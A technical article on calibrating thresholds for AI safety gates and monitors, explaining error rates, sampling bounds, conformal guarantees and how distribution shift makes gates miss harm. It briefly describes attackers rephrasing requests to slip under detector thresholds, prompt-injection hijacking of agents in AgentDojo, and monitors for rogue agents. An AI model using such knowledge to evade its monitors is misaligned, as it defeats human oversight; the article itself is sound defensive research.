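# Do safety gate thresholds set on small control sets survive distribution shift?

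## Gate thresholds, error rates and kinds of shift

A safety gate is an automated check on what goes into an AI system or comes out of it. A detector gives each example a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The gate passes examples that score below a threshold and flags or blocks those at or above it. Operators usually set the threshold once, on a small held-out set of harmless and harmful examples, and then apply it to all traffic. That set is the control set, which many papers call the calibration set.

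A distribution shift is a difference between the examples in the control set, or their scores, and those the gate handles in use. Some shifts make the gate flag a larger share of harmless requests, some make it miss a larger share of harmful ones, and some do neither but change how likely a flagged request is to be harmful.

A flag can stop a request, queue it for a human reviewer or send it to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an example of rerouting. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a restricted biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. According to an Anthropic help page, these checks run on every request to the Fable models, and some flagged requests get no substitute answer.

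### Three kinds of detector

A text classifier reads only the words. One example is Llama Guard, a fine-tuned language model that classifies prompts and responses (Shire and Kim, 2026, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*). A cruder text detector scores how improbable a prompt is under a language model. This can expose attacks that append strings of odd characters. It does much less against a harmful request in ordinary prose (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AUROC*).

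A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. These activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the numbers from one middle layer by a fixed set of weights, adds them up and averages the result over the tokens. Training chooses the weights so that harmful prompts get high scores. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

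The third option is to use a language model as a judge, giving it the conversation and an instruction to assess it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the judge is the same Claude model that held the conversation. It classifies whether the request was potentially harmful and what kind of harm it involved, and assigns a priority score for how urgently a human should review it.

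Some language-model judges have no adjustable threshold. The one that Kramár and colleagues use returns a verdict directly, so the wording of its instructions determines the cutoff and the operator has no number to adjust. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 allows only a few thresholds, and none of them may give the error rate the operator wants. Kramár and colleagues also combine a probe with a language-model judge in a cascade that has two thresholds on the probe's score. Inputs with low scores pass, those with high scores trigger the gate, and the language model decides the cases in between.

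### Error rates and the operating point

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the gate flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful examples that it passes. The detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is one minus the miss rate. A gate's operating point is its false-positive rate and detection rate at its threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones, because it judged a missed weapons request to be far worse than a false positive.

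A common way to set the threshold is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and use the score that only 1% of the harmless control examples exceed. With 200 harmless examples, the top two or three scores determine the threshold, so it is subject to sampling error even without distribution shift.

Suppose that harmless inputs have scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that harmful inputs follow the same curve with mean 3. For a threshold T,

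false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(T − 0), miss rate = Φ(T − 3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and 25% misses. One harmful input in four gets through, although the centres of the two curves are three standard deviations apart.

The most common summary of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the means in standard deviations. Here d is 3, so the AUROC is 0.98. *HalluTracer* (2026) derives the formula for probes that predict whether a model's answer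 is true.

A gate can have an AUROC of 0.98, which looks excellent, and still have a 25% miss rate, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many with false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators deploy a score, a rule for combining scores and one threshold, not an AUROC.

Gao also shows that an error rate means little unless its unit is stated. A gate can meet its target error rate per message but far exceed it per task. Suppose a task has 20 harmless messages, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If they cluster in the same few tasks, it can be as low as 1%.

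The last quantity is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Neither error rate reflects it, since each is measured on only one class, but it strongly affects the share of flags that are correct. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the example gate catches about 750. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags are correct.

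### Four things that can change

The harmless traffic can change. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that curated instructions, a convenient source of harmless control examples, can differ substantially from what people type into a chatbot. A shift in harmless traffic changes the false-positive rate but not the miss rate. If the mean harmless score rises from 0 to 0.5, false positives go from 1% to 3.4%. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.3, they reach 3.7%. A 1% threshold depends entirely on the upper tail of the harmless scores, and a modest change in the bulk of the distribution can multiply the share of scores above the threshold.

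Harmful inputs can change, and attackers may be trying to change them. This affects only the miss rate. If attackers find a phrasing that the detector scores lower, and the harmful mean falls from 3 to 2, misses rise from 25% to 63% while false positives stay at 1%. The harmless traffic shows no sign of the change, and misses, unlike false alarms, rarely lead to complaints.

A gate's miss rate can rise without any new attack if the mix of harmful inputs changes. Suppose nine in ten harmful control examples come from a familiar kind with a mean score of 3, and one in ten from a subtler kind with a mean score of 1. The gate misses 25% of the familiar kind and 91% of the subtler kind, or 32% overall. If the subtler kind grows to half of all harmful inputs, the overall miss rate rises to 58%, even though no input's score has changed.

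The monitored model can change, which matters most for probes. A probe's weights stay fixed, but a new release of the model produces different activations for the same prompt, and the probe was not fitted on them. Shire and Kim isolate this case by keeping the prompts the same and replacing the model. Both error rates can then change at once. If every score falls by 0.5, misses rise from 25% to 43% and false positives fall to 0.2%. If every score rises by 0.5, misses fall to 12% and false positives rise to 3.4%. Shire and Kim say that a gate "fails closed" when its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" when that rate falls to half or less. By that rule, the gate fails open when scores fall and fails closed when they rise. The drop in scores is easier to mistake for an improvement, since users see fewer false alarms.

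This problem doesn't affect a text classifier that takes only prompts as input, because the words are the same whichever model answers them. A classifier that takes responses as input is still partly affected, since a new model writes differently. With self-assessment, the model is also the judge, so changing the model changes the judge too.

Finally, the base rate can change by itself, which statisticians call label shift. Both error rates stay the same, but the mix of harmful and harmless messages changes. If harmful messages go from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the share of flags that are correct in the example rises from 7% to 43%, and ten times as many harmful messages get through.

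Whether that counts as the threshold failing depends on what the operator promised. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, study a similar gate in driving that rejects a laser scanner's doubtful detections of cars. Their target limits the share of wrong detections among those the gate accepts. Such a target can be missed because wrong detections became more common, even if the gate treats each kind of detection the same as before, while a limit on the false-positive rate or the miss rate can't be exceeded for that reason.

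In practice the changes happen together, and the volume of flags isn't enough to tell them apart. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the example gate flags about 1.1% of traffic. If that figure rises to 3.4%, harmless messages may be scoring half a point higher, or the base rate may have risen to about 3.3%. An operator should loosen the gate in the first case and call for more reviewers in the second.

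### Ranking failure and threshold failure

When a gate's error rates have changed, a new threshold can repair them if the scores still separate harmful from harmless inputs. This is a threshold failure, in which the threshold is simply in the wrong place. In a ranking failure, the scores no longer separate the two classes well enough, so every possible threshold gives an unacceptable combination of false positives and misses. The table applies this distinction to the two bell curves. Its last column gives the miss rate after the operator has moved the threshold to bring false positives back to 1%.

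| Change | False positives | Misses | AUROC | Misses after a reset to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 0.98 | 25% |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 43% | 0.98 | 25% |
| Every score halves | under 0.001% | 95% | 0.98 | 25% |
| Harmful mean falls to 2 | 1% | 63% | 0.92 | 63% |
| Harmless mean rises to 0.5 | 3.4% | 25% | 0.96 | 43% |
| Base rate changes | 1% | 25% | 0.98 | 25% |

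When every score falls by 0.5 or is halved, only the threshold fails. The order of the examples doesn't change, and AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays at 0.98 even where the gate misses 95% of harm. Moving the threshold to 1.83 after the fall, or to about 1.17 after the halving, restores the original operating point.

After the drop in the harmful mean, false positives are already at 1%, so resetting the threshold to that rate changes nothing. To get misses back to 25%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.33 and accept 9% false positives. If 9% is too many, the detector itself has to improve. The AUROC is still fairly high at 0.92, and whether that counts as a ranking failure depends on the error rates the operator can accept. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing stand-in measurements, gives the general argument that a transformation that preserves the order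 of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so lost ranking information calls for a new score rather than an adjustment of the old one.

The rise in the harmless mean is a mixture. Resetting the threshold fixes the false positives, but the gate then misses 43% of harmful inputs because the harmless and harmful curves are now closer together.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. Translation moves all the scores by a constant, and attenuation weakens the signal relative to the noise. AUROC doesn't change under translation, and although it changes under attenuation, the change doesn't identify the cause. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones, input by input. A tight line with a slope of one and an intercept of −0.5 would indicate the constant fall in the table, and a tight line with a slope of one half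 would indicate the halving. Wide scatter around the line means that the order of the inputs has changed, which no threshold can undo.

That comparison requires scoring the same inputs twice, so it suits a change of model. When the inputs are new, they have no old scores to compare against, and distinguishing a ranking failure from a threshold failure requires new labeled examples, including harmful ones.

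## Choosing the threshold and sizing the control set

Before setting a threshold, an operator has to decide what it should achieve. Four rules are common: cap the false-positive rate, cap the miss rate, minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, or maximise a summary score called F1. These rules can give very different thresholds for the same detector and control set. The size of the control set determines how precisely the operator can estimate the threshold.

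### Four rules and their uses

A false-positive budget suits a gate whose flags are reviewed by people. A team that can review 2,000 false flags out of a million messages a day has a budget of 0.2%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 language-model judges that the company MagicSchool runs on its educational AI. Once real failures became rare, even a 1% false-positive rate was enough to swamp them and overwhelm the analysts. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for a local linguistic context, reports that false positives in deployment hurt the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

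At a given base rate, the share of flags that are correct depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go rogue, 8.1% of the test runs were rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of them with 5.6% false positives, so 60% of its flags were correct. A pattern-matching monitor caught 86% with 78% false positives, so only 9% of its flags were correct, hardly better than picking runs at random. At lower base rates, a larger share of flags is wrong, even with good detectors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms at a base rate of 2%.

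A miss-rate cap suits a gate where a single miss could be catastrophic. It is mathematically the same problem as a false-positive cap with the labels swapped, as *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* notes for medical decisions. Doctors may want to detect as many high-risk patients as possible under a limit on false positives, or to flag as few low-risk patients as possible while still detecting a required share of high-risk ones. In practice, the miss-rate cap is harder to use because it needs harmful control examples, which are scarcer than harmless ones.

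A threshold strict enough to catch every harmful example in the control set can also flag many harmless ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxicity classifiers and gave each a "pessimistic" threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful examples, so that none of the 100 got through. Of 100 harmless examples, this threshold flagged 59 for the classifier built on BERT, a small language model, 83 for the one built on GPT-2, and only 3 for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

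Operators can combine the two caps. MagicSchool's engineers first cut the flags to as many as analysts could read, then used a pool of egregious failures to check that the judges still caught severe cases.

The weighted-cost rule puts a price on each error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for a detector that outputs the probability of harm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the gate should flag an example when

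probability of harm ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss),

where C_fp is the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1%. It can thus be right to stop something that is probably harmless, and Elkan's example is a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Kramár and colleagues used cost weights for their Gemini probes.

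The rule makes the trade-off explicit, but it requires agreed costs and scores that are true probabilities at the real base rate. Few detectors produce such scores. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical detector, tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding their threshold empirically. Costs and base rates are also often uncertain, so Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* for evaluating forecasts over a range of thresholds and base rates. They reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most used a fixed threshold or looked only at the top-ranked cases.

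F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flags that are correct. It can be computed without specifying how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which helps explain its popularity in benchmarks. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, the F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5.

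Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. A weaker detector therefore gets a lower threshold. If the detector is useless and gives every example the same score, the F1 rule flags everything, however rare harm is. The decision on one example also depends on the others in the set. The rule flags an example with a 10% chance of being harmful if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but passes it in a large batch where every other example has a 50% chance. Both properties are undesirable in a gate on mostly harmless traffic.

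### How the control mix moves the threshold

The likelihood ratio of a score is the number of times more common that score is among harmful examples than among harmless ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* states formally, no rule with the same false-positive rate detects more than one that flags whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some cut. The four rules differ in where they put the cut. With a base rate b, the weighted-cost rule flags when

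likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − b)/b × C_fp/C_miss.

If misses and false positives are weighted equally and half the control set is harmful, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 1. Kezins and colleagues set their less cautious thresholds with Youden's rule, which maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate and gives the same result. With the same weighting, the threshold rises to 9,999 if one message in 10,000 is harmful.

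The effect is large in the earlier example of two bell curves with means 0 and 3. The likelihood ratio at score s is e^(3s − 4.5), which reaches 1 at a score of 1.5 and 9,999 at 4.57. With a threshold of 1.5, the gate misclassifies 6.7% of each class, which is good performance on the balanced set. But in traffic with one harmful message in 10,000, it flags about 717 messages for each harmful one it catches. With a threshold of 4.57, it has almost no false positives but misses 94% of harmful messages.

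Correcting only the base rate makes this gate useless because the calculation still treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad, when a miss is worse. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the cut drops to about 10 and the threshold to 2.27, which gives 1.2% false positives and 23% misses. That is close to the gate with a 1% false-positive budget. Choosing such a budget implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is. In this example, a 1% budget is optimal if a miss is about 840 times as bad as a false positive at a base rate of one in 10,000, or about 84 times as bad at one in 1,000.

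The threshold that gives the best F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe prompts. On a balanced control set it is 1.46, and the gate misses 6% of unsafe prompts. When one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, it is 3.35, and the gate misses 64%. The F1 peak at a threshold near 0.1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* therefore depends on that benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe prompts, and an operator can't assume it holds for live traffic.

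Capping either error rate avoids this problem because neither rate depends on the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a worked example in which the positive class becomes twice as common as the negative one. The threshold that minimises total errors falls to 0.65 and the false-positive rate rises to 25.7%, while the threshold that caps the false-positive rate at 5% stays at 1.65. But a change of mix within a class, such as more fiction among harmless requests, can still change that class's error rate.

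Capping false alarms also means that any loss of detector quality shows up as missed detections. *Assessing the reliability of cellular decision making*, a study of how well cells detect a chemical signal, compares normal cells with mutants that separate signal from noise less well. The equal-prior rule, which sets the threshold at 1, gives 3% false alarms in normal cells and 21% in the mutants. A rule that fixes false alarms at 10% keeps that rate in both, but detection falls from 99% in normal cells to 67% in the mutants.

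### Sampling error without any shift

Suppose n harmless control examples are independent draws from the harmless traffic and no two scores tie. The operator sets the threshold at the r-th highest control score and flags only inputs that score strictly above it. The true false-positive rate, q, is the share of all harmless traffic that scores above the threshold, so it varies with which examples are drawn.

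To find out how much, we can replace each score with its tail share, the fraction of harmless traffic that scores higher. The tail shares of random harmless examples are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the score distribution. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest tail share, which is q. Since q is the r-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, it follows a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution, with mean r/(n + 1).

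The true rate exceeds a budget α exactly when fewer than r of the n examples come from the top α of harmless traffic. The chance of that is a binomial sum:

P(q > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j), for j from 0 to r − 1.

For 95% confidence, the operator takes the largest r that keeps this chance at or below 5%. The most cautious choice is the highest score, with r = 1, and the sum is then just (1 − α)^n. Even this choice works only if

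n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

The table gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples for 95% confidence.

| False-positive budget | Threshold at highest score | At second-highest | At third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 200 harmless examples, an operator cannot certify a 1% budget by setting the threshold at any observed score. An operator who sets it at the third-highest score, leaving 1% of the control examples above it, has a 68% chance of exceeding the budget in use. The true share of harmless inputs above that threshold could plausibly be as high as 3.1%.

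This method comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises one error rate while capping the other. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned it into a procedure for any detector that outputs a score. They train the detector on half of the examples in the class whose errors they want to cap, and set the threshold on the other half. They also simulated the usual shortcut, which is to choose the lowest threshold with at most 5% false positives in the sample. Across 1,000 random data sets with about 500 negative examples each, only about half of these thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several splits of the data, did no better. With exactly 500 negatives, the order-statistic rule would leave 16 scores above the threshold, while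 the shortcut leaves 25.

That safety margin makes the gate miss more harm. In the bell-curve example with 299 harmless examples, the certified threshold for a 1% budget is the highest score, typically about 2.83, and the gate misses about 43% of harm instead of 25%. With 3,000 examples, the certified threshold is the 21st-highest score, and the gate misses about 30%. The extra control examples don't change the detector, but they let the operator use more of the budget. More training data can improve the detector itself, but *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee on the capped error doesn't require any particular amount of it.

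*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds for every threshold at once and adds √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) to the target rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 299 examples and 95% confidence, a 1% target guarantees only that the true rate is at most 8.9%, so the order-statistic bound is much tighter for a single threshold. Conformal calibration uses the same ranks but bounds the average error over possible control sets.

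Mislabelled examples can undo this precision. If a few harmful prompts get into the harmless control set, they probably have the highest scores and push the threshold up. In the bell-curve example, three such prompts would typically raise a threshold set at the highest score to about 3.8, where the gate misses about 80% of harmful prompts. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that label noise makes the original procedure too conservative, and corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score. An operator with a small control set can instead read the highest-scoring examples and check their labels.

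### Certifying the miss rate

The same arithmetic applies to harmful examples. If a gate catches all 50 harmful control examples, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate, β, is 5.8%, from (1 − β)^50 = 0.05. When the gate misses none, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples. To certify a miss rate below 1%, the gate has to catch 299 out of 299 independent harmful examples, or at least 472 out of 473.

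Kezins and colleagues' pessimistic thresholds had no misses on 100 examples, which allows a true miss rate of up to 3%. The classifiers then scored 10,000 harmful examples from the same data set, ToxiGen. The thresholds were 0.13 for BERT, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.80 for Llama, while the lowest scores among the 10,000 were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, respectively. All three gates therefore passed some known harmful text, despite having no misses on the first 100 examples. Their miss rates could still be within the 3% limit, because the lowest scores don't show how many examples fell below each threshold.

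Rare harms are especially hard to certify. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where the error to cap is missing a killing. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded one. Using half of those to set the threshold gives 30 cases, one more than a 10% cap requires at 95% confidence and far too few for a 5% cap. Tong and colleagues suggested a 20% cap on misses, at 90% confidence, for users who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

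### Ties, near-duplicates and repeated steps

The order-statistic bound assumes independent examples. Coarse scores can also make a small false-positive budget unusable. If a judge that grades from 1 to 10 gives the top grade to 4% of harmless examples, an operator with a 1% budget must either accept at least 4% false positives or flag nothing. Flagging scores strictly above the threshold keeps the false-positive guarantee valid under ties, as Gao shows, but it lets through every harmful example whose score equals the threshold.

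In theory, the operator can flag tied examples at random, in the proportion that exactly uses up the budget. Identical requests would then get different treatment, and an attacker whose request was flagged could try again. *TWGuard* obtains finer scores by reading the probability that the guard model assigns to its first output token. This helps less if the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Most models tested in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), including GPT-5.4, gave polarised ratings when asked how likely an unethical action was, while human ratings were spread roughly evenly.

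Near-duplicates make a control set look larger than it is. If 300 harmless prompts are rewordings of 30 templates, and all versions of a template get nearly the same score, the set holds only about 30 independent examples. Setting the threshold at the highest score then supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the false-positive rate, instead of 1%. Duplicates across data splits also make a test easier than real use. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set occurred in the corresponding training set.

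For agents, the operator has to decide whether one example is a step or a whole task, since false flags add up over the steps. If a task has ten independent steps, a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes 40% per task. To keep the per-task rate at 5%, the operator would need a per-step rate of about 0.5%.

A safer method is to take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold on those maxima. A 5% budget then requires 59 independent tasks, however many steps they contain, and the steps within a task needn't be independent.

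### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied these rules to four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the task is to detect high-stakes inputs. In the second setting, from the research programme LASR, the task is to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request. The third uses AgentDojo, a test environment in which text returned by a tool contains instructions meant to hijack an agent, and the task is to predict whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the task is to predict whether a browser agent will fail at what it was assigned. Refusals and failed assignments aren't harmful in themselves, but the thresholding problem is the same.

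In each setting, Gao compared a monitor based on visible text and context, a probe, and a joint monitor that combined them. Gao set thresholds at 95% confidence for budgets of 5% and 10% and applied them unchanged to test data. The table shows results for the joint monitor. The second column counts independent harmless calibration units, such as inputs or tasks.

| Setting | Harmless units | AUROC | 5% budget: false positives, detection | 10% budget: false positives, detection |
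|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent harmless task templates, but a 10% false-positive budget requires 29 at 95% confidence. With 23 templates, setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 12.2%, so Gao's procedure set no finite threshold and raised no alarms. A careless report could present this as a false-positive rate of zero. At 90% confidence, 22 templates would have been enough for the 10% budget.

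In the first two settings, detection rates were only 64% to 78% despite AUROC above 0.93, short of Gao's project requirement of 80%. The joint monitor still beat the text-based one, catching 64% versus 38% in Models Under Pressure at the 5% budget. That setting had just enough examples to set a 5% threshold, and the gate used only 0.7 percentage points of its 5% budget, so a larger control set might have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. LASR had a larger calibration set, and Gao attributes the shortfall there at 5% mainly to overlap between the two classes' scores.

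Gao also retrained the LASR probe specifically for low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-positive budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false positives. This experiment was exploratory, and a version trained for the 5% budget did worse than the original probe. In Chen and colleagues' results, too, a higher AUROC did not always mean better detection at a low false-positive rate. On the model Ministral 8B, their best unsupervised method by AUROC scored 0.914 and caught 67.5% of unsafe responses at 5% false positives, while a standard anomaly detector with an AUROC of 0.829 caught 69.4%.

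The gap was largest on AgentDojo, where a secondary probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each case contains up to ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold has to exceed nearly all the highest scores from harmless attempts. When Gao recalibrated the text-based monitor for one attempt per case, it caught 36% of harmful cases at the 5% budget, compared with 5% with ten attempts. These samples are small, and Gao labels the AgentDojo test insufficient because it had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum set in advance.

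The false positives at the 10% budget are harder to explain by small sample size. The main probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of the maximum scores from 100 harmless cases, with a certified upper limit of 8.9% on the false positive rate. On the test set, the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the text-based and joint monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of the probe flagging 14 or more would have been 0.17%. Gao used separate user tasks for the two sets and concludes that the sets' scores were distributed differently. More calibration cases from the same tasks would have reduced the sampling error but not this difference.

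## Conformal guarantees and what shift does to them

The high-confidence rule in the previous section keeps the error rate within its limit for almost every control set an operator might draw. Conformal calibration, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, limits only the average error rate over those sets, so it needs fewer examples. It assumes that the control examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new one is equally likely to take any rank. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but generally fails when the distribution shifts between the control examples and the new one.

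### A threshold that bounds the miss rate

Suppose an operator has 100 harmful control examples and wants to miss at most 5% of harmful inputs. The operator sorts the 100 scores and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest. A new harmful example makes 101 scores, and if it is exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. In general, with n harmful examples and a limit α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

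k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, and P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only reduce the miss rate, because the gate flags scores equal to the threshold. The calculation uses no harmless examples, so it gives no information about the false positive rate. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means 0 and 3, the threshold would typically be about 1.3, and the gate would flag about 9% of harmless inputs.

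With fewer than 19 harmful examples, a 5% limit gives k = 0, and the gate has to flag everything. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest score among them. A 1% limit needs at least 99 examples to avoid flagging everything. The high-confidence rule needs at least 59 examples for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

The 4.95% is an average over control sets, and the operator has only one. By the same argument as for false positives, the true miss rate follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution. About 44% of control sets give a gate that misses more than 5% of harmful inputs, and about one in 20 gives a gate that misses 9% or more. A high miss rate doesn't average out over traffic, because the gate applies the same threshold to every message. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5% has to set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.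 In the bell-curve example, that raises the false positive rate from about 9% to about 19%.

A false-positive limit works the same way with the ranks reversed. The operator with 200 harmless examples, who could not certify a 1% limit with high confidence, can set a conformal threshold at the second-highest score. The false-positive rate then averages just under 1% across gates set this way, but this operator's gate has a 40% chance of exceeding 1%.

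### Fire alarms without a shift

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested this method on two public image detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, in a setting where exchangeability holds by design. He randomly split 4,306 labeled test images into two halves, set the threshold using the fire and smoke images in one half, and measured errors on the other. He repeated this 200 times for each of three ways of scoring an image and for miss-rate limits of 10%, 5% and 1%.

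In all 18 settings, the average miss rate was at or just below the limit. The rate varied by about one percentage point between splits, so some splits exceeded the limit. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, and with each image scored by the detector's highest confidence in any one object, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. The thresholds that met the 5% limit were typically 0.28 for YOLOv8n and 0.42 for YOLOv5s.

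At the 5% limit, false alarms were between 1.2% and 3.0%, but at the 1% limit they were between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some of the missed images scored zero because the detector found nothing in them, so no useful threshold can catch them.

The limit also held only for fire and smoke images as a whole. At the 5% limit, YOLOv8n missed 0.4% of images with both fire and smoke but 8.2% of images with smoke alone. If smoke-only images became more common, the overall miss rate could rise above 5%. Early warning depends on smoke-only images, since smoke often appears before flames.

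### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from all-or-nothing errors, such as misses, to other losses. An operator could assign a loss of 1 to a missed weapons recipe and 0.1 to a missed insult, or define the loss as the share of an agent's harmful steps that the gate let through.

Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on control example i at threshold t. The loss must never rise when the threshold falls, and it must have a maximum, B. The operator chooses the highest threshold for which

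(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B accounts for the worst possible loss on the new example. With 100 examples, a 5% limit and a loss of 1 per miss, the rule allows four misses in the control set, which again puts the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

The proof compares this threshold with t*, the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. The operator could choose t* only by also knowing the new example's loss.

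1. The new example's loss is at most B, so the operator's threshold is never higher than t*.
2. A lower threshold never increases the loss, so the new example's loss at the operator's threshold is at most its loss at t*.
3. The value of t* depends on the collection of n + 1 examples, but not on which of them is new. If they are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t* is the average over the collection, which is at most α.

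Only the third step relies on exchangeability. If attackers start sending inputs that score lower, the new example is more likely to have one of the low scores in the collection, and the average over the collection understates its expected loss. The step can also fail without any change in traffic. If engineers choose a probe's layer because it performs well on the control set, the control scores are no longer exchangeable with new ones.

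The rule keeps the expected loss close to the limit, which leaves almost no margin for a shift. For independent examples and losses that vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 control images to limit the share of missed tumor pixels in medical images to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

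### Losses that hide failures

Some natural targets break the requirement that a lower threshold never increases the loss. For example, the share of passed outputs that are harmful can rise, because a lower threshold can remove more good outputs than bad. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail almost completely with such losses, giving an expected loss close to B. One repair replaces each loss with the worst loss at any stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a less pessimistic repair applied to the average loss, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a guarantee from stability, which roughly means that adding one example has little effect on the calibration result.

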